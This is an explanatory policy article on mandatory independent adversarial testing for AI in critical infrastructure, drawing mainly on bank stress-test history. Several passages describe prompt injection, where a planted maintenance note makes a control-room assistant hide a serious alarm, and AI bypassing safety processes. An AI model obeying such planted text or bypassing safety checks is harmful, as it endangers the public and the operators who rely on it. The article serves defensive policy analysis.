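# Mandatory Independent Adversarial Testing, with Public Findings, for AI in Critical Infrastructure

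## What the proposal asks for and which systems it covers

Mandatory independent adversarial testing is a proposed rule that would require organisations running artificial intelligence (AI) systems in critical infrastructure, known as operators, to let outside testers attack those systems as a criminal or a hostile state might. A high-level account of the findings would then be published. Critical infrastructure means the power, water, transport, health care, finance and similar systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or security. The idea has precedents. Central banks stress-test commercial banks by calculating how much capital each would have left after a hypothetical severe recession, and financial and nuclear regulators require simulated attacks on the institutions they oversee.

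### Four demands

The proposal combines four requirements, each of which could exist without the others: testing must be mandatory, the testers must be independent, they must act as adversaries, and the findings must be public.

Many rules compel infrastructure operators to act without requiring independent adversarial testing or public findings. Under the European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, for example, operators must normally notify an authority of a serious disruption within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The operator writes the notice itself, the process involves no adversarial testing, and the notice goes to officials rather than the public.

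Testing is independent when the tested organisation neither employs the testers nor controls their selection, pay or findings. Independence comes in degrees. A university group that buys a commercial AI product and examines it at its own expense is independent, but no law requires the testing and the group has no duty to publish. A company's in-house "red team", staff whose job is to attack their employer's product, does adversarial testing that is not independent. A company that posts its new model's test scores online reports publicly, but it chose and ran the tests itself.

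The precedents also match the proposal only in part. Bank stress tests are compulsory and their results are public, but they model a recession, which does not adapt to a bank's defences. Simulated attacks on banks do adapt, but the bank and its supervisor keep the detailed findings confidential.

Removing any one demand changes the policy substantially. If testing is voluntary, the operators with the weakest systems can opt out. If operators pick and pay the testers, they can choose lenient ones. If the testing is not adversarial, it covers only the conditions its designers thought of. Without publication, customers and other operators of the same product learn nothing from the test.

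### Which infrastructure counts

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to ..." that their loss would be debilitating for security, the national economy, or public health or safety (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)). The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes this wording as asset-centric, meaning that officials identify important assets and consider what would happen if they were destroyed. The statute does not name any sectors, but presidential directives list 16. According to the State of Maine, these include energy, water, transport, health care, financial services, dams, chemicals, commercial facilities and the defence industrial base.

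The EU defines critical infrastructure as any asset, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive's annex lists 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and large-scale food production and distribution. National governments then identify which organisations count as critical.

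The lists differ mainly because lawmakers wrote them for different purposes. The American definition grew out of concern about terrorism and military strength, which helps to explain why it includes arms makers. The EU wanted to keep services running across its internal market, and it left defence and national security to its member states. It had also tried protecting individual sites in energy and transport under a 2008 directive, but a 2019 evaluation, cited in the newer directive's preamble, found that protecting single assets could not prevent all disruptions in networks that cross borders and depend on one another.

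For AI the difference matters most at the data centre. The EU annex covers providers of cloud computing and data centre services. In the United States, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the data centre industry has no critical-infrastructure designation, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. In August 2026, CyberScoop reported, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to designate key AI models and companies as critical infrastructure. The group relied on a four-part framework from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By the group's summary, a candidate must be a coherent sector, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination with government must bring a real benefit. Such a designation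 could let a testing rule apply directly to AI developers, whom the current proposal reaches only through the operators who use their models.

Neither definition determines which AI systems inside a designated organisation need testing. A grid company may use one AI model to balance supply and demand and another to draft job advertisements. A workable rule therefore needs a second criterion, based on what the system can change or whose decisions it influences. The EU's AI Act has such a criterion in its high-risk category.

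American experience shows the risk of setting that filter too loosely. When the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate critical assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets. A later priority list, with thresholds for deaths, economic loss, evacuations and security effects, held 1,404 assets in May 2021, of which 88 were in the top tier. A programme of serious attack exercises would be feasible for 88 assets but not for 77,069.

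### What the AI does and how it could fail

Forecasting is among the more established uses. In its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, described how machine learning can improve its forecasts and give control-room staff real-time recommendations. A grid has to match supply to demand continuously. If a forecast of demand or wind power is badly wrong, too few power stations will be ready, and staff may have to buy emergency power or cut customers off. An attacker might be able to cause such an error by supplying false weather data, without tampering with the forecasting software.

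Errors in fault detection do less harm. Southern California Edison's AWARE system (T&D World, 2025) looks for small distortions in the electrical waveform that may show equipment is under stress before it fails. If the system misses one, the utility repairs the equipment after it breaks, much as it did before it had the system. Frequent false alarms would do harm more slowly, because crews would learn to ignore the alarms.

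Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are starting to be introduced into control rooms. The Electric Power Research Institute has made aLLarMa freely available for trial, a tool that picks out critical alarms and lets staff ask questions in plain English about alarms and network data (EPRI, 2026). At the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US research laboratory, Choi (2026) presented a similar alarm tool in *Control Room of the Future*, with an AI model that runs on the premises. Many alarms can sound at once in a large disturbance, and if a summary leaves out the one that matters, staff could lose the minutes in which they might still contain a local fault. Unlike forecasting software, these tools are also vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection. A language model processes its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in an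 equipment label or a maintenance note can act as a command.

AI can also influence operational technology, the computers that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the agency and its foreign partners issued in December 2025, warns that models can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes. Even without an attack, a model trained on last year's data from a water works can gradually choose the wrong settings as pumps wear and demand shifts. If that model could also override a safety check on chemical dosing, it could make the water unsafe.

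In finance the typical use is fraud detection. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, documents live systems in fraud and financial crime, payments, insurance and capital markets. techUK (2026) reports that participants at an industry panel in July 2026 credited AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence) with cutting fraud by a third, which is the users' own estimate. A criminal who discovers what a fraud model overlooks can repeat the trick across thousands of accounts, and a model that becomes too strict will block honest customers' wages and rent.

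### How common it is

Finance has the best figures, thanks to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that the mix of firms had changed. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents:

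| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of these firms expected to let agents do things like execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. So agents with that much autonomy are still rare, but nearly half of the firms already have software agents that act under rules, and an attacker can probe those rules.

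These figures are self-reported by regulated firms, and they overstate adoption across the sector. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. Larger firms adopted at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and they matter more for a testing rule because their failure would do the most harm. The public record for power and water looks thinner than for finance. It consists of descriptions of single systems rather than counts of firms using AI, so a regulator would have to begin with an inventory.

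*The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July 2026, describes firms moving from AI systems that recommend actions to ones that take them. It predicts that the risk will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole financial system.

In the Bank of England survey, some 57% of firms rated the present risk of AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. Much of that worry is about attackers who use AI, whereas the proposal concerns weaknesses in the AI that a bank itself runs. Testing a bank against such attackers would cover all its defences, including parts with no AI in them, and a bank could do well on one test and badly on the other.

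### Who can see and fix a flaw

Operators often run AI that others built. Typically, a developer trains a general-purpose model, a vendor builds a product around it, and the operator connects the product to a plant or a payment system.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually fix |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's internals, complaints from many customers | The model's behaviour, by retraining or filtering |
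| Vendor | The product's code and its standing instructions to the model | What the model reads and which tools it can use |
| Operator | The live service, its staff, its own incidents | Permissions, human approval steps, the off switch |

Suppose testers plant an instruction in a maintenance note, and a control-room assistant follows it and hides a serious alarm. The operator can remove the assistant's ability to hide alarms that same day. The vendor can change how the product handles notes in its next release. Only the developer can make the underlying model less likely to follow such instructions, and retraining takes longer and may change how the model behaves in other situations.

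Third parties provide 39% of the AI systems in the British survey, but 53% of those that firms class as highly material. The latter share was 35% two years earlier. Limited transparency is an obstacle to buying AI from outside, according to 34% of respondents. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the *Financial Times*, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own safety assurances. The report also notes that one faulty update from a supplier could affect many institutions at once.

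The proposal puts the testing duty on the operator, who often cannot inspect or repair what the testers break. The test has to cover the assembled system, not just the developer's model, because the vendor's connections and the operator's permissions determine how much damage a misbehaving model can do. The operator therefore needs a contract that lets testers attack a supplier's product and requires the supplier to act on the findings. Results also become outdated when a supplier replaces the underlying model. techUK urges technology providers to be more open about model changes and retirements, which would at least let operators know when a new test is due.

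### What adversarial testing is and is not

In an adversarial test, testers start with a goal, such as getting a fraudulent payment approved, and keep changing methods until one works or time runs out. If none works, that shows only that these testers did not find a way with the time and access they had.

A benchmark evaluation gives the system a fixed set of tasks and counts the correct answers. It is easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but the tasks do not change in response to the system's weaknesses.

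An audit compares an organisation's records and practices with a standard. In the full British survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, so an auditor who checked only for policies would pass nearly all of them. Only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews of their systems.

Ordinary penetration tests are also adversarial, but they usually target networks and conventional software through weaknesses such as an unpatched server or a stolen password. Even with flawless network security, an AI system can accept a harmful instruction through the interface its users type into every day.

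Incident reports give testers real cases to imitate, but through them the authority learns of a weakness only after it has threatened or disrupted the service. The EU directive provides for a detailed report within a month of the incident, where relevant. In the United States, CISA proposed a rule on mandatory cyber incident reports in April 2024, and in February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was still arranging town hall meetings to hear comments on it.

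## How a bank stress test works

US bank stress tests meet three of the proposal's four demands. They are compulsory, public and independent, because the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) runs the calculation itself, but they are not adversarial. They also show that firms may try to influence a test when its results cost them money. Banks sued the Fed for a say over the test's contents, and in September 2026 they got much of what they wanted.

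### Capital and the common equity ratio

A bank pays for its loans and other assets mostly with debt, mainly customers' deposits, which it must repay. The rest of the money is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and does not have to be repaid. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, so the bank can still cover its debts as long as some capital remains.

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risks using the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides what is essentially shareholders' equity by risk-weighted assets. Riskier assets have higher weights. In the US, the weights are 0% for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

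A hypothetical bank has $40 billion of Treasury securities, $60 billion of mortgages and $70 billion of corporate loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 30 + 70 = $100 billion. If it has $12 billion of CET1 capital, its ratio is 12.0%. If it sold all its Treasury securities and lent the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets would rise to $140 billion and the ratio would drop to 8.6% without the bank losing any money.

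### The 2026 test from start to finish

The Federal Reserve begins with a scenario, a hypothetical path for the economy over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and economic output shrinks by 4.6% (Federal Reserve, 2026). House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Unemployment rises to at least 10% however low it starts, so the shock is larger when the economy is strong. Otherwise the test would be easiest at the end of a boom, when banks may have taken on the most risk. Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock", a sudden move in market prices on top of the recession.

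Each bank must send the Fed detailed data on standard forms, covering its loans and their borrowers, its securities and trading positions, and its past income and costs. The bank does not choose the models used in the test. The 2026 test used balance sheets from the end of 2025.

The Fed's models then turn the scenario into losses. For many types of loan the core of the calculation is a multiplication:

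expected loss = probability of default × share lost after a default × amount owed

Suppose the scenario raises the probability of default on the invented bank's $70 billion of corporate loans to 10%, and the bank loses 40% of what each defaulting borrower owes. The expected loss is 70 × 0.10 × 0.40 = $2.8 billion. Other models estimate losses from securities, trading, and events such as fraud and lawsuits. Others project the bank's revenue and running costs, because a bank keeps earning interest and fees in a recession. The Fed adds the income and subtracts the losses each quarter, then divides the remaining capital by risk-weighted assets. If the invented bank loses $7 billion in total and earns $4 billion after costs, its capital falls from $12 billion to $9 billion, and its ratio falls from 12.0% to 9.0% if risk-weighted assets stay the same.

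For the 32 banks in the 2026 test, projected losses came to about $708 billion. Credit cards accounted for roughly $200 billion of that, commercial and industrial loans for $160 billion and commercial property loans for $75 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and recovered to 12.7% by early 2028, the end of the scenario. Every bank stayed above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%. Anyone can look up a single bank in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, where the low point is 9.2% for Wells Fargo and 15.3% for the American arm of UBS.

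The 2026 fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the current rules began in 2020, compared with 2.8 points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, higher loan losses and smaller gains on securities made the fall 0.4 points deeper than the year before, while higher projected interest income made it 0.5 points shallower. RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) notes that the Fed attributed part of the 2025 improvement to "unintended volatility" in its models. A bank's published score can therefore improve because the test changed, even if the bank is no safer. The same could happen with an AI system if testers changed their methods between rounds.

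The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test counts the extra income banks earn from high interest rates but largely misses how much those rates reduce the value of their bonds. The scenario also assumes that rates fall in a recession, so it doesn't cover a recession in which inflation keeps them high. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who previously led its supervision of banks, noted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the test also ignores contagion, the extra losses that arise when several large banks are in trouble at once. The Fed compensates by making cautious assumptions elsewhere in its models.

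### How the result becomes a requirement

Since 2020 the Fed has used the test to set a stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that each large bank should hold on top of the 4.5% minimum. The formula is:

stress capital buffer = the larger of (a) 2.5% and (b) the fall in the CET1 ratio from its start to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends

All amounts are percentages of risk-weighted assets. The Fed adds the dividends because its projection assumes the bank pays none to ordinary shareholders, but banks often keep paying them well into a downturn.

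The invented bank's ratio fell 3.0 points, from 12.0% to 9.0%. If it plans to pay dividends worth 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.0% + 0.4% = 3.4%, which is above the 2.5% floor. Its total requirement is then 4.5% + 3.4% = 7.9%. Eight banks that are important to the global financial system must also meet a surcharge.

With a ratio of 12.0%, the bank has 4.1 points to spare. If a real recession pushed the ratio down to 7.0%, the bank could stay open because it would still be above the minimum. But it would be short of its buffer, and American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains that banks in that position face limits on payouts to shareholders and on executives' bonuses. The limits tighten as the shortfall grows. A bank with a worse test result must hold more capital, and the cost rises gradually rather than depending on a single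 pass mark.

Because the buffer cannot go below 2.5%, a bank with the same dividends gets the same buffer for any fall up to 2.1 points. The average fall of 1.6 points in 2026 would therefore have given it the minimum. But the 2026 results changed no bank's requirement, because the Fed had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Barr dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the buffers should reflect the banks' current risks.

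### From an emergency measure to an annual rule

In a speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Barr recalled that confidence in the banking system had broken down by the autumn of 2008 as large banks faced questions about their losses. In response, the Fed and other regulators ran the first stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), on the 19 largest bank holding companies in early 2009. The banks estimated their own losses under a common scenario, and supervisors checked and adjusted the figures. In May the regulators published results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion within six months. The US Treasury stood ready to supply whatever they could not raise from investors.

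Congress made the tests permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required the Fed to test large banks every year and publish a summary of the results, and required the banks to run their own tests. A 2018 law exempted smaller banks and let the Fed test some others less often. Many of the less complex banks now take part every other year, which is why the Fed tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

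In 2011 the Fed began the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), which it ran alongside these tests. Each bank submitted a plan for its dividends and share buybacks. The Fed could reject the plan on quantitative grounds if the payouts would leave the bank below a minimum capital ratio in the stress scenario. It could also reject the plan on qualitative grounds if it did not trust the bank's own planning, for instance because its data were poor or its managers could not estimate losses properly. In 2014 Citigroup's capital met the minimum, but the Fed rejected its plan because of weaknesses in how the bank projected income and losses across its global business. In 2018 the Fed also rejected the plan of Deutsche Bank's American subsidiary on qualitative grounds.

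The qualitative objection let the Fed act on whether a bank understood its own risks, which the ratio could not measure. Banks disliked it because its criteria were hard to predict and a public rejection was embarrassing. In 2017 the Treasury Department recommended that the Fed stop rejecting plans on qualitative grounds alone. In 2019 the Fed dropped the objection for most banks and began to phase it out for the rest. It said it did so because capital planning had improved, and that ordinary supervision, which is confidential, would deal with the remaining weaknesses. A year later the stress capital buffer replaced the quantitative objection. A formula had now replaced the supervisor's judgement, which made the contents of the models far more important to the banks.

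An AI testing rule would require a similar choice. Testers could report only whether their attacks worked, or they could also judge whether the operator would have noticed the attacks and repaired the flaw by itself. The broader judgement is more informative, but CCAR's history suggests it would be harder to defend against complaints that it was arbitrary.

### The European version

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, coordinates a test of the largest European banks, normally every two years. The EBA writes a common method, and the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the financial system, supplies the adverse scenario. The banks do most of the calculation themselves, each using the method and scenario to project its own balance sheet over three years.

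A bank that calculates its own stress test results has a reason to choose flattering assumptions, so the method restricts its choices. For example, the bank must assume that its balance sheet does not shrink or change its mix, so it cannot claim that it would sell its worst assets in time. The rules also cap some kinds of income. The European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors then compare the bank's results with those of similar banks and with their own models, and they send back results that look too good. In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) went further and projected the banks' interest income with a central model.

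The European test has no pass mark either. The supervisor uses the results in its yearly review of each bank to help set "Pillar 2 guidance", the extra capital it expects the bank to hold. The ECB groups banks by how far their ratios fell, then adjusts the figure for each bank. A bank that drops below the guidance does not face automatic limits on payouts, but it can expect closer supervision. The quality of a bank's work on the test can also affect its binding requirements, so Europe retains a weak form of the qualitative objection.

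| | United States, 2026 | European Union, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculates | The Fed | Mostly the banks, under EBA rules and supervisors' checks |
| Banks tested | 32 | 64 |
| Period covered | Nine quarters | Three years |
| Projected losses | $708 billion | €547 billion |
| CET1 ratio | From 12.8% to a low of 11.2% | From 15.8% to 12.1% |
| Usual consequence | A binding buffer, set by formula | Guidance, set partly by judgement |

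The European ratio fell by 3.7 points, more than twice as far as the American one. This does not show that European banks are weaker, because the tests use different scenarios, periods and accounting rules, and the EBA assumes that balance sheets stay unchanged, so banks cannot adapt as they would in reality. The two designs offer different models for testing AI. Under a European-style rule, operators would attack their own systems using a set method, and the supervisor would check their work. This is cheaper and uses the operators' knowledge, but it would not meet the proposal's requirement for independence.

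### The dispute over showing banks the test in advance

The Fed has long published the results, but until recently it withheld the full details of its models and usually released each year's scenario in February, after the date of the balance sheets being tested. Banks therefore could not calculate their capital requirements in advance.

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open the test to public comment. Industry groups sued soon afterwards. They included the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League, and they objected that the framework was too opaque (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, their legal argument was that the scenarios should go through "notice and comment", a procedure in which a US agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's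 responses before adopting it. The stress capital buffer strengthened the banks' case, because a change in a model could now raise a bank's legal requirement just as a change in a regulation would.

In April 2025 the Fed proposed to base each buffer on the average of two years' results. In October it proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year, invite comment on the scenarios and on any major change to the models, and move the date of the tested balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September. It released the existing models in full the same day.

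Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, made the case for due process in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). She argued that the tests had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful appeal, and that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. She said disclosure would let banks plan their capital and let outsiders find errors in the models. The record supports part of her argument. The projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio shrank by a percentage point between 2024 and 2025, and the Fed conceded that its models were partly responsible. A bank has a fair complaint if its capital requirement changes for that reason.

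Barr cast the only vote against the October package, and one of his main objections was that banks could game the test. A bank that knows the models can buy more of the assets whose risks they underestimate. It can also make its balance sheet look safer just before the test date, or take out temporary hedges (financial contracts that offset losses) that it could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks bought the same assets, the test would create a new danger for the whole system. Barr also expected banks to neglect their own risk models in favour of the Fed's, creating a "model monoculture" in which they would all miss the same risks.

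Barr argued that public comment could bias the models even if banks did not game the test. Banks will object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them, so most corrections will lower the loss estimates. Yearly consultations could also make the models slow to change as banks invent new products. And the Fed could not undo the disclosure if it turned out to be a mistake.

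According to Barr, if the Fed had used its proposed new loss models in 2024 or 2025, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equal to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed replied that changes to its revenue models would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and costs, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. Neither side had measured gaming itself. Barr noted that the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

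The calendar in the Fed's October proposal would partly prevent banks from adjusting their balance sheets to suit the test. According to KPMG's *FRB Proposed Rules on Stress Testing Transparency*, the Fed would publish the models by 15 May and the scenarios by 15 October. A bank that first sees the scenario in October cannot change its 30 September balance sheet, but it can learn in May which loans the models treat leniently and acquire them over the summer. The 2026 test offers little evidence on how banks would behave. They saw the draft scenario in October 2025, two months before the balance-sheet date, but the buffers were frozen from February, so they gained nothing from a better result.

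The Fed adopted both sets of changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account is a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The final rules closely follow the proposals. The public can comment each year on the scenarios and on major model changes. Averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year without changing much overall.

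Averaging makes capital requirements easier to plan for but slower to respond to changes in risk. Suppose the invented bank's ratio falls by 2.0 points in one test and by 4.0 in the next, because it has taken on riskier loans. With dividends of 0.4%, the latest result alone would give a buffer of 4.4%, while the average gives 3.4%. The bank would not reach the full 4.4% until a third test also showed a 4.0-point fall. The Levy Economics Institute makes the same criticism, arguing that when risks are growing, capital requirements will rise too slowly to keep up with them.

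As an alternative, Barr had suggested that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed could then keep changing its scenarios and use them to look for weak spots, while other rules determined how much capital banks must hold. Banking Dive reported that Barr admitted this would make requirements less tailored to each bank, and proposed individual requirements to compensate. The Bank Policy Institute replied that Barr's proposal would abandon the progress towards transparency. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants supervisors to use the test as a flexible tool for finding vulnerabilities and pressing banks to correct them.

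The same tension would arise in testing AI, and its severity would depend largely on the penalty for failure. If an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) automatically triggered a fine or an extra charge, operators would have a strong case for seeing the attacks in advance. But an operator that knew the exact wording of an attack could block that wording without fixing the underlying weakness. If operators instead had to repair the flaws that testers demonstrated, they would have less need to see the attacks in advance, because they could contest a finding after the test by asking the testers to repeat the attack.

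## What publishing bank stress test results did

Supervisors have to decide how much to publish about each bank's result. Published results have usually given investors new information, most clearly in the United States in 2009. But in 2010 and 2011, European supervisors published reassuring results for banks that soon needed rescue.

### What investors learned in 2009

Most of the evidence comes from event studies, which measure how share prices move around an announcement. Researchers first estimate how a bank's shares normally follow the market. Suppose they usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 2% around the announcement, the shares would be expected to rise 2.4%. If they rise 5%, the difference of 2.6% is the "abnormal return". A large abnormal return suggests that investors learned something. It doesn't show that the information was correct or that the bank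 became safer.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, applied this method to 18 of the 19 banks in the first American test, leaving out the lender GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares. Nine of the 18 needed more capital under the test. The table shows average abnormal returns over three days around each of four events. Averages weighted by the banks' market value are in brackets.

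| Event in 2009 | Banks that needed capital | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, 10 February | −1.2% (1.2%) | −1.3% (−0.4%) |
| Clarification of the consequences, 23–25 February | 24.6% (16.8%) | 1.9% (−0.1%) |
| Publication of the method, 24 April | −3.9% (2.4%) | 3.2% (0.5%) |
| Publication of the results, 7 May | 12.8% (10.1%) | 3.1% (−2.2%) |

The biggest market reaction came more than two months before the results. In late February the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, indicated to Congress that the government would not use the test as a reason to nationalise banks, and the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital. Shares in the weaker banks jumped but those in the stronger banks barely moved, so investors had already largely worked out which banks were weak. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell relative to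 the cost for the stronger banks. Bondholders had less reason than shareholders to care about the terms of new capital, so Peristiani and colleagues attribute part of the reaction to relief about nationalisation.

Shares in the weaker banks rose again in May, even though regulators confirmed that those banks were short of capital. The total shortfall was $75 billion, below the consensus forecast of $100–200 billion. The researchers used each bank's February share movement to estimate the shortfall investors had expected. After adjusting for that estimate, they found that banks with larger shortfalls had worse returns in May. Investors had known which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were.

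The sample is small, and February's share movements are an indirect measure of expectations. The researchers also estimated normal price behaviour from the year to June 2007, before the crisis, so some of the "abnormal" returns may reflect the larger price swings of 2009. All three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Still, the difference between the two groups in February is too large to dismiss easily.

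Publication also affected banks outside the test. When the Fed released its method in April, shares in the next 50 largest banks fell 3.0% to 5.4% more than the market model predicted. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that investors used the document to work out how regulators might judge those banks too.

### Later tests in the United States and Europe

Evidence on the later tests depends partly on how researchers average the results. If half the banks' shares rise 3% and half fall 3%, the average change is zero, even though investors learned something about every bank. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, therefore measured the size of each movement regardless of direction. They compared 17 to 23 tested banks with 39 to 53 large untested banks across nine publication dates from 2009 to 2015.

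The average abnormal share price movement when results were published was 2.75% for tested banks and 2.38% for untested ones. Tested banks' share prices moved significantly more than normal on seven of the nine publication dates, and trading volume rose on all nine. Banks with riskier assets and more debt reacted more strongly, as did untested banks whose shares usually moved with those of the tested group. But the cost of insuring the tested banks' debt changed significantly only in 2009. Lenders apparently learned little from the later results about the chance of a bank defaulting, perhaps because a severe recession seemed unlikely.

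*How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) compared American and European tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that the American tests' effect on markets faded. Flannery and colleagues agree that later reactions were smaller than in 2009 but found no clear further decline after 2011. Investors probably had less to learn once the panic was over and they were used to the annual tests.

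*The Certification Role of the EU-Wide Stress Testing Exercises* (Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques, 2022) examined the 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021 tests, with an average of 37 listed banks in each. On the day before publication, share price movements had little connection with the results. After publication, each extra percentage point of projected capital was associated with an abnormal return 0.34 percentage points higher. The third of banks with the best results gained 0.18 points on average, and the variance of their returns, a measure of how much the price swings, fell by 28%. The third with the worst results lost 0.80 points, and their variance rose by 19%. Results in the middle had little effect.

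These modest price changes suggest that the tests helped investors tell banks apart without dramatically changing their view of any bank. Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, found the same pattern in twelve American and European tests from 2010 to 2018. Shares rose in banks that passed and dropped sharply in banks that failed.

### Ireland and Dexia

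A share price can react to a test result that is badly wrong. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, the EBA's predecessor, coordinated a test of 91 banks. Seven failed, none of them Irish, according to Deutsche Welle's *Stress tests* (2010). The pass mark was a capital ratio of 6%, using a broader measure of capital than CET1. Bank of Ireland's ratio was 7.1%, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July* (2010) state that neither Bank of Ireland nor Allied Irish Banks (AIB) needed more capital than the regulator had required in March.

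By the end of November both banks were waiting for bailouts from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, the Mail & Guardian reported in *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010). Ireland's rescue package came to €85 billion.

The adverse scenario included a loss of 12.8% on Irish government debt but no default by any country. The European Central Bank's vice-president said considering a default would have been "self-contradictory". Michael Schroeder, an economist at the Centre for European Economic Research, defended the test to Deutsche Welle, arguing that the banks had already shifted some of their problems to the government by the time of the test. That explains why the banks passed, but it also made the result weak, because AIB's plan to raise capital relied on a guarantee from the Irish state, which soon needed a rescue itself.

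The EBA ran the next test in 2011. The core capital ratio of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, fell from 12.1% to 10.4% under stress, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*. The benchmark was 5%. The EBA published the results on 15 July, and Dexia ranked 13th of 91 banks. On 10 October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to restructure the bank and guarantee up to €90 billion of its financing.

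The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). That is a fair point about forecasting, but the test also had gaps in its design. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances and reviewed the EBA's early work in 2014, noted that the test did not examine the quality of banks' assets. The test also did not cover liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when its lenders want their money back, even though a bank with enough capital on paper can still run out of cash.

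The same review lists other banks that passed and later needed public money. Spain's Bankia passed with a projected ratio of 5.4%. The government nationalised it in 2012, and the bank restated its 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. A stress test can't give a reliable result if the accounts it starts from are wrong, however severe the scenario. The 2011 test found a total shortfall of €2.5 billion, at eight banks. A test that Spain commissioned a year later estimated that Spanish banks alone needed close to €60 billion in additional capital.

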